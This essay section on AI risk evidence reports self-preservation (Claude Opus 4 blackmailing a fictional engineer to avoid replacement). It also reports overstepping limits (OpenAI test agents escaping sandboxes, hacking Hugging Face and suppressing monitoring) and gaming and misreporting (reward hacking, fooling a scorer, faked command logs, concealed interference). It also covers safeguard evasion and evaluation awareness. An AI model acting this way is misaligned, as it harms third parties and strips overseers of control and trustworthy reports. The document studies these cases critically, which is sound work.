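Advocates often cite the companies' own precautions as evidence of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Zhang and colleagues note that the decision was partly due to in-house trials, which had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. A month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" level of biological risk under its rules, according to Fortune (2025).

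Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said it had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. Its decision to apply the safeguard fits the Rio version of precaution, in which a credible threat and an affordable measure are enough to justify acting. The decision shows how the company handles uncertainty, and citing the safeguard as proof of danger treats the precaution as its own justification.

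A company's decision to adopt safeguards is still some evidence of risk. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company that adopts them is probably more worried than one that only issues a warning. But that worry rests mostly on the company's tests, so a reader who has already taken account of the tests should not count the safeguards as separate evidence.

If nobody uses a protected model in an attack, the safeguard may have worked, or there may have been no attack to prevent. The METR post nevertheless argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Good filters take months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions the filters block.

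Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because some of these participants may never have triggered a safeguard, and many of the questions came from tests of ordinary laboratory knowledge. The finding does show that people can get a great deal of relevant help without running into safeguards.

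### Which rules the evidence supports

The case for screening DNA orders is the strongest, and it depends least on beliefs about AI. Companies that make DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. This hinders any attacker who has to buy DNA, whether they learned what to do from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate. The trials do not measure how well screening works, because the researchers supplied the materials, but they do give a reason to keep improving it. In Reflection's tests, the best open model averaged 46 percent on a computer exercise in getting past screening software, though nobody ordered any DNA.

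Safeguards on models that companies run themselves are also easy to defend. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would cost $20 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and that AI doubles that chance. AI then adds $20 billion a year to the expected loss. Filters that removed half of that would save $10 billion a year, enough to cover a great deal of engineering and some lost customers. The $1 trillion restriction in the earlier example would take fifty years to pay for itself, even if it removed all the added risk. These figures are made up, but the laboratory trial cannot rule out a doubling, which would be enough to justify the filters.

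Other measures don't require limits on models. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes faster development of medical countermeasures, earlier warning of outbreaks and access to advanced models for trusted defenders. The company would gain from selling that access, but most of these measures would also help against a natural pandemic.

Zhang and colleagues ask for something closer to licensing. They want governments and developers either to demonstrate that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or to add much stronger protections. This keeps Wingspread's burden of proof but adds an alternative. The alternative is essential because the proof may be unattainable, and a law that required it before every release would in practice be a ban. A trial with 153 people over eight weeks could not rule out a doubling. According to the METR post, the trial cost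 $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

The post suggests large trials about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. A testing law could realistically require this, and at $1.9 million a trial it would cost the industry very little. The law could also specify what makes a trial informative, such as a comparison group with only internet access, models with their safeguards switched off, some trained participants, and publication of the results regardless of outcome.

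This schedule works only if a developer can respond to a worrying trial result. A company that runs its own model can tighten the filters, but a company that has released its model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It also cannot rely on the model's training to refuse requests, because users can retrain the model. Beam refused 65 percent of the high-risk biological requests in one test, the second-highest rate among the 13 open models. Eleven of them refused 61 percent or less, and most of those eleven refused less than 36 percent.

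There is therefore a good case for stricter testing before a developer releases a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a service. The evidence does not yet support a general ban on open weights. Most novices who used open models to plan an attack made no progress, and a ban in one country would leave foreign models available. No trial has yet compared trained biologists using an open model without its safeguards with a comparable group using only the internet. If the first group did much better at real laboratory work, there would be a strong case for holding back the weights of any more capable model, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released.

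## Laboratory tests in which models deceive or disobey

The biology trials measured how much a model helps a person who intends harm. Researchers also test whether the model itself deceives or disobeys the people it works for. These tests nearly always use invented settings, because no company would let a model try to blackmail a real employee.

In these tests, researchers give the model a goal or let it infer one. They then introduce a conflict, such as news that its developer plans to replace it, and give it an opportunity to resolve the conflict by misbehaving, for example by exploiting a secret. Because a model can respond differently to identical prompts, they run the scenario many times and count the runs in which it misbehaves.

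### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known example is in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The model's instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

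In Anthropic's test, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models attempted blackmail less often.

The 84 percent rate comes from a test that researchers deliberately designed to leave Opus 4 no choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred to email pleas to people who could change the decision.

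Other researchers have since rerun the scenario. *TrustMI* (2026) tried it on six open models. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) changed parts of the prompt and used an experimental version of Qwen, a Chinese open model.

| Model | Condition | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Replacement shares its values | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Explicit goal, threat of replacement | 76% |
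| Five other open models | Explicit goal, threat of replacement | 0% |
| Experimental Qwen, first series | No goal | 11% |
| Experimental Qwen, first series | Prompt states that the situation is real | 7% to 17%, depending on where the statement appears |
| Experimental Qwen, second series | No goal | 18% |
| Experimental Qwen, second series | Goal that puts results above ethics | 38% |

One sentence about goals doubled the experimental model's blackmail rate, while three other goals did not raise it. Models with a rate of zero may have behaved better, or they may have been weaker and missed the opportunity. Any single figure for how often "AI" blackmails people is just one from a very wide range.

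### What newer models do

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted mostly of chat conversations and so had not taught the Claude 4 models how to behave when they could act through tools. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI usually do. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on invented stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

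Anthropic now claims that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this kind of test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. The significance of a perfect score depends on how the model was trained. Kutasov and colleagues trained one model on scenarios that closely resembled the test, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22 percent to about 3 percent, but its behaviour in a wider set of audits did not improve. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails, but it misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

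Models still fail in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agents had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models often interfered openly but never concealed interference in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and tuned this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5.

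Companies report improvement in their own system cards for 2026. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit. Its smaller Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the recent Opus and Mythos models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

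*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects some of the mixed results that outside testers got with Astra. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, caught Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17 percent of runs of a simulated research task. The UK's AI Security Institute found malicious actions in as many as 12 percent of runs when the instructions left it unclear whether internet access was allowed. As in the reruns of the blackmail test, the results depend heavily on the situation.

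### How the stories change in retelling

Fortune's headline on the blackmail test, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), omits that the engineer and the affair were fictional, though the summary underneath includes this. Coverage also overstated the good news. When heise online reported the perfect scores, it wrote that the problem was now considered solved, although the scores cover only one family of tests.

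The most famous story of AI deception comes from the system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the popular version, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, so it hired a person through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. The New York Times repeated the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the retellings usually omit a researcher's help. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 could not browse the web. The prompts and the full transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4 also received hints about lying.

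GPT-4 did produce a lie that suited its task, and that was worth reporting in 2023. But the episode is not evidence for the claims that make the story frightening, that the model devised the plan or could have carried it out alone.

The drone story had even less evidence behind it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator kept calling off attacks, the drone killed the operator. Newspapers around the world reported this as the result of a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

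In this case the journalists reported the speaker's words accurately, and the error was his. The story is a scenario, like those about extinction, and a fairly good one, since it explains how a badly chosen reward could lead a machine to act against the person supervising it. But it is not evidence that any system has done this, and advocates who still cite it as a test are mistaken.

The student's op-ed changed the story of o1 and its oversight mechanism more subtly, by leaving out that the model in such tests is told to achieve its goal at all costs.

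### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors work at the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. They argue that researchers who study scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, are repeating the mistakes of psychologists who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

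The most famous of those apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a phrase. Nobody had worked out how often an ape would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. Herb Terrace of Columbia University eventually recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

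Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in the CAPTCHA story and in papers that dwell on a few striking transcripts. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a similar lack of outside checking in a pilot study of ten papers on making models safe. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and one person did all the coding.

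Summerfield and colleagues' more damaging complaint is that the tests lack controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That may show only that models follow instructions. In shutdown tests, the model receives two conflicting orders, to finish a task and to let itself be switched off. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between desserts as often as between finishing and shutting down, the shutdown result would show confusion about instructions rather than a drive to survive.

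They also object to mental terms. One Anthropic paper uses forms of "pretending" 137 times, though a model can play any number of characters and has no obvious true self behind them. Nobody infers that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is violent at home. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail, published a year later by the company whose model did it, is similar.

Some newer studies have better controls. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the conditions of a test one factor at a time. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and the researchers varied only a sentence about how the label would be used. When the prompt stated that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent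 of the time. The figure fell to 27.8 percent without that sentence and to 16.7 percent when the consequence was reversed. Ordinary confusion about the task cannot explain these differences, because the task did not change.

### Does it matter why a model misbehaves?

Defenders of these tests reply that a harmful act does harm even if the model is only playing a role, since an agent with an email account can send real threats. Lynch and colleagues cite a real case in which a software volunteer rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. If a model acts like a villain whenever its situation resembles a thriller, people have reason to worry that it will do the same in a real office when a similar situation arises.

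This is a reason not to dismiss role-play as harmless, but the cause of the behaviour still matters for predicting and preventing it. Summerfield and colleagues note that a model that is only following instructions is less worrying, because people can instruct it to do something else. Lynch and colleagues themselves want different safeguards for models that overlook a harm than for models that recognise it and carry on.

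A test can also reveal a failure while there is still time to fix it. Apollo Research examined an early version of Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against using the model even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of the deception to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it reduced before release. It did not repeat Apollo's tests on the finished model but relied on similar ones of its own. The blackmail test, though contrived, also led Anthropic to a real gap in its training.

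Some researchers argue that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues answer that scientists should not let the importance of an outcome affect how they interpret the evidence, or they will end up believing what they fear. Their position need not conflict with Price's lower bar for disastrous risks, since a legislator can act on a weak finding and still describe it as weak.

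### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that researchers are testing it. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues object to the term. They argue that a model can sort test transcripts from real ones without knowing its own situation, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its computer is. Whatever it is called, the ability to tell tests from real use can bias a result in either direction.

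Suppose a model treats nine in ten laboratory runs as tests, and misbehaves in 2 percent of those and in 10 percent of the runs it treats as real. The measured rate would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 percent. In ordinary use, where it treats every run as real, the rate would be 10 percent. Now suppose the two rates are reversed because the model plays along with a dramatic plot when it recognises a test. The measured rate would then be 9.2 percent, and the rate in ordinary use would be 2 percent.

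Models that suspect a test may act more safely or less safely, and there is evidence for both. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39 percent of the others. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) says its own figures may be too low because models may behave better when they suspect a test. But in one *SayDo* run the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, added that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that most often concealed its interference, also mentioned being tested most often. It concealed interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned being tested and 4 of the 8 in which it did not, a difference too small to mean much.

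There is no simple way to correct test results for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers adjusted this awareness inside several models, and the size and direction of the effect differed between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

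The problem is now serious enough to undermine good results. Apollo, quoted in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded that Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. OpenAI also concedes in its system card that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, which makes the model harder for researchers to check.

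### From a test rate to the real world

The expected number of incidents in a year is N × s × r, where N is the number of times people use a model as an agent, s is the share of uses in which the dangerous situation arises, and r is how often the model misbehaves when it does. A constructed test such as the blackmail test estimates r for one version of the situation, but it does not estimate s. Suppose N is a billion and r is 84 percent. There would be 84 incidents a year if the situation arose once in ten million uses, and 84,000 if it arose once in ten thousand.

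Tests that find no misbehaviour also have limits. At 95 percent confidence, 20 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

A company could estimate s by searching records of real use for cases where an agent had a goal, a conflict and an opportunity to misbehave. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its 54,000, shows ordinary behaviour better than testing in an invented office. According to TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic tested that model in a trial period inside the company and in simulated workplaces that it believes the model could not tell from real ones. Independent groups could repeat the important tests while leaving the model ordinary ways out of the conflict.

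The most direct way to check a test would be to compare its prediction with the model's behavior after release. OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers. If it published how often its monitors found a given kind of misconduct, others could see whether the tests had overestimated or underestimated it. The published count would be a minimum, because Astra sometimes evaded similar monitors when researchers told it to try.

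Until companies publish such figures, a high rate of deception or disobedience in a constructed test is a good reason to limit what an agent can do unsupervised in that kind of situation, but it barely helps legislators estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They could ask for more detail from the assessments that SB 53 already requires developers to summarise, starting with the prompts, the comparison conditions and the number of runs.

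## The AI hacking incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the target was real, whereas the company, the engineer and the affair in the blackmail tests were invented. The attack is one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing AI development, and it is the best documented of the hacking incidents that AI companies have disclosed since 2025.

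### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it left out the filters and instructions that restrain them in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but could use a shared internal service to install software.

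Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them used the shared service to leave a request for help, which other agents found and answered. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents also found a way onto the internet through the shared service.

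OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent of them used the message board. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

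Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws and login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its publicly downloadable models. The agents then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

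The known damage is far below SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. But the agents had more access than they used. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who wanted to do harm might have reached those developers too.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after they had broken in, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

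OpenAI could have known much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several times the company missed a warning sign or failed to act on one.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Managers of incident response still did not grasp the significance in early July |
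| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the shared service as a message board during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the gaps it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack |

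The behaviour had begun in ordinary training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed and tried to break through the network controls to fetch them. Four days later another agent, missing a scientific data file, left a note asking other agents to upload it.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI blames four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting each other's goals. Training had encouraged the cheating. In one case, an agent received a high reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

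OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. In a test it built after the attack, the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT made them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The company says its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Similar monitors already covered most of its internal coding work in July, but not these tests.

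Both claims come from OpenAI alone, since the outside investigators had agreed not to examine its safeguards. OpenAI had also improved its monitors with hindsight, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the agents as hunting for solutions. Within about four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. They then reasoned that the scorer would check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary and did not raise their scores.

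The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions marked in the text.

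The investigators' evidence corrects an early account in Fortune (2026), whose heading said that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own commands, but these fakes were small trials aimed at the scorer, and the investigators rarely found an agent trying to deceive people.

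### Misuse by people and action nobody asked for

The *Breakthrough Journal* essay that criticised RAND's extinction study also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that obeys an order to make a biological weapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. The complaint is fair, but the two cases are easy to separate. Only the model that hacks the website is misaligned, because it does something that nobody asked for. The other case is a person misusing an obedient model.

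The espionage campaign in the student's op-ed was misuse. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state group in November 2025. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including which data to take. AI could therefore have done 80 to 90 percent of the work, as claimed, under close human control, because people still made the most important decisions. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attack, and outsiders still cannot check how autonomous the campaign was.

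Other incidents from 2026 are closer to the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The models had been asked to attack something in these tests, but not these organisations. Meta has also found that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which all came from 10 of 122 test runs.

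OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than its rivals, partly because it began publishing reports under a new framework in September. The first batch covered six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover them until months later. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

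Some disclosures don't involve an attack. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

The distinction between misuse and unrequested action matters for regulation. To prevent misuse, a company has to check who its customers are and what they ask for. Those checks would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was the only user.

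### A warning or an engineering failure

Many people who study AI risk regard the attack as a warning that companies are losing control of their systems. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". One of the three outside investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says it might be the last warning people get. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that such events have so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. Amodei also fears a larger swarm within a year.

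The *Breakthrough Journal* essay offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had rewarded cheating that it failed to notice, set its agents impossible tasks with an almost unlimited computing budget, switched off its usual safeguards and put the agents in a badly secured sandbox. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted on their own initiative. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial first published by Bloomberg, likewise blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can fix with known security practices. According to the security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the account leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

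The two sides hardly disagree on the causes. Everything on the *Breakthrough Journal* list also appears in OpenAI's reports, and OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. An engineering failure can also start a catastrophe. Badly designed training can produce a dangerous agent without giving it a will of its own, and the harm depends on what the agents can reach and how quickly somebody stops them.

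The main disagreement is over whether known safeguards will keep working as models improve. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that they will. If that reduction had applied to the number of agents that joined the attack, 7 would have joined instead of 700, but running 100 times as many agents would bring the number back to 700. This calculation assumes that each agent joins independently, whereas in July the agents recruited one another. More than 50 were using the message board within a few hours of its first message. Seven agents might never have found each other, in which case safeguards would help far more than the calculation suggests. But a single agent found the login details that the others then used, so seven could also have been enough to carry out the attack.

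Later events give some support to each side. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. If so, the monitoring worked but the shutdown procedure failed, and both are ordinary engineering. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is more worrying, because a safeguard is much less reassuring if an agent can switch it off.

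That disclosure also weakens the *Breakthrough Journal* claim that every high-profile incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits, as do the spreadsheet task and the missing data file in May. The article's narrower claim, that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in a commercially released model with reasonable safeguards, holds up better.

The attack also gives some support to Carlsmith's premise that some AI agents will seek power. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. But they did this to pass a test, and they got in each other's way. The attack is good evidence that agents can acquire access nobody meant them to have, but weak evidence that they would try to keep it.

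### Official action since October

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He rejects what he calls science-fiction fantasies about the attack and calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta therefore holds the engineering view but still wants a court to intervene. The suit relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The Wingspread organisers complained similarly about who bears the cost of a new product, but in this suit the state still has the burden of proof.

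According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. The figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the practices in question, either of which could cost the company far more.

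Other authorities have moved more slowly. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states demanding transparency, although the announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly describes the research model as one OpenAI had released. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Türkiye Gazetesi's *OpenAI ve Anthropic'e soruşturma! 700'den fazla ajan kontrolden çıktı*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their global annual revenue. The EU's AI Act has exemptions for research, which may matter a great deal here, but the Commission could still treat the breaches as a sign of inadequate risk assessment.

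### Which rule would have helped Hugging Face

Licensing would probably have made the least difference. Hawaii's bill, for example, covered only deployed products, and OpenAI never meant to deploy the model that led the attack. A deployment licence might even have led to more tests like ExploitGym, because a developer has to learn what a model can do before arguing that it is safe. A licence to train or test powerful models would have applied, but its value would have depended on its conditions. Conditions on sandboxes and monitoring would have amounted to a containment standard.

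A licensing requirement that kept capable models off the market could also have made the attack harder to investigate. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf says that safety limits on several closed models stopped the company from using them to analyse the attack. The company switched to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own computers.

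A training pause in force that spring would have prevented this attack by stopping OpenAI from training the research model. It would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work, and the same weaknesses might have caused trouble when training resumed. The six-month pause that campaigners asked for in March 2023 would have ended almost three years too early to prevent the attack. Pausing only this model after the alert of 27 June would have disrupted far less work and come two weeks before the break-in.

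OpenAI briefly stopped its hacking tests after the outage in early July. It closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had a new message board. The managers had not understood what the first board was for. This supports Amodei's point that a delay is useful only if people use the time well.

Incident reporting could have given an earlier warning, but only under a broader definition of an incident than California's, which depends mostly on injury or enormous damage. If the law had required a report whenever an agent in a test reached the internet without permission, the warning would have depended on when the reporting period began. Starting from 26 May, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Starting from the alert of 27 June, it would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the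 break-in, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June.

California's emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop. Reporting would mainly have helped inside the company, because someone senior would have had to read and sign a description of agents sending each other messages. Even this benefit depends on staff recognising an incident, and a reporting deadline does not help if the company discovers the incident months later. The gap between 27 public reports and more than 80 private ones is a reason to make reporting compulsory. A law would also need to define a loss of control, since the two totals may count different things.

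A yearly audit might easily have missed the danger signs. The break-in came 46 days after the first successful escape to the internet, so an auditor visiting on one random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving between the two. An auditor who examined the design of the tests could have found the main weakness on any visit, because OpenAI already knew that its monitors did not cover the tests. Under the Illinois law, though, the auditor would have had no reason to object unless OpenAI's own framework required monitoring. The evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside companies would have had a better chance of noticing the danger signs, since they would have been there throughout.

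The investigation by METR and Redwood shows how much outsiders can learn in six days with good access, but also the limits of a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that while drafting they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not depend on such invitations.

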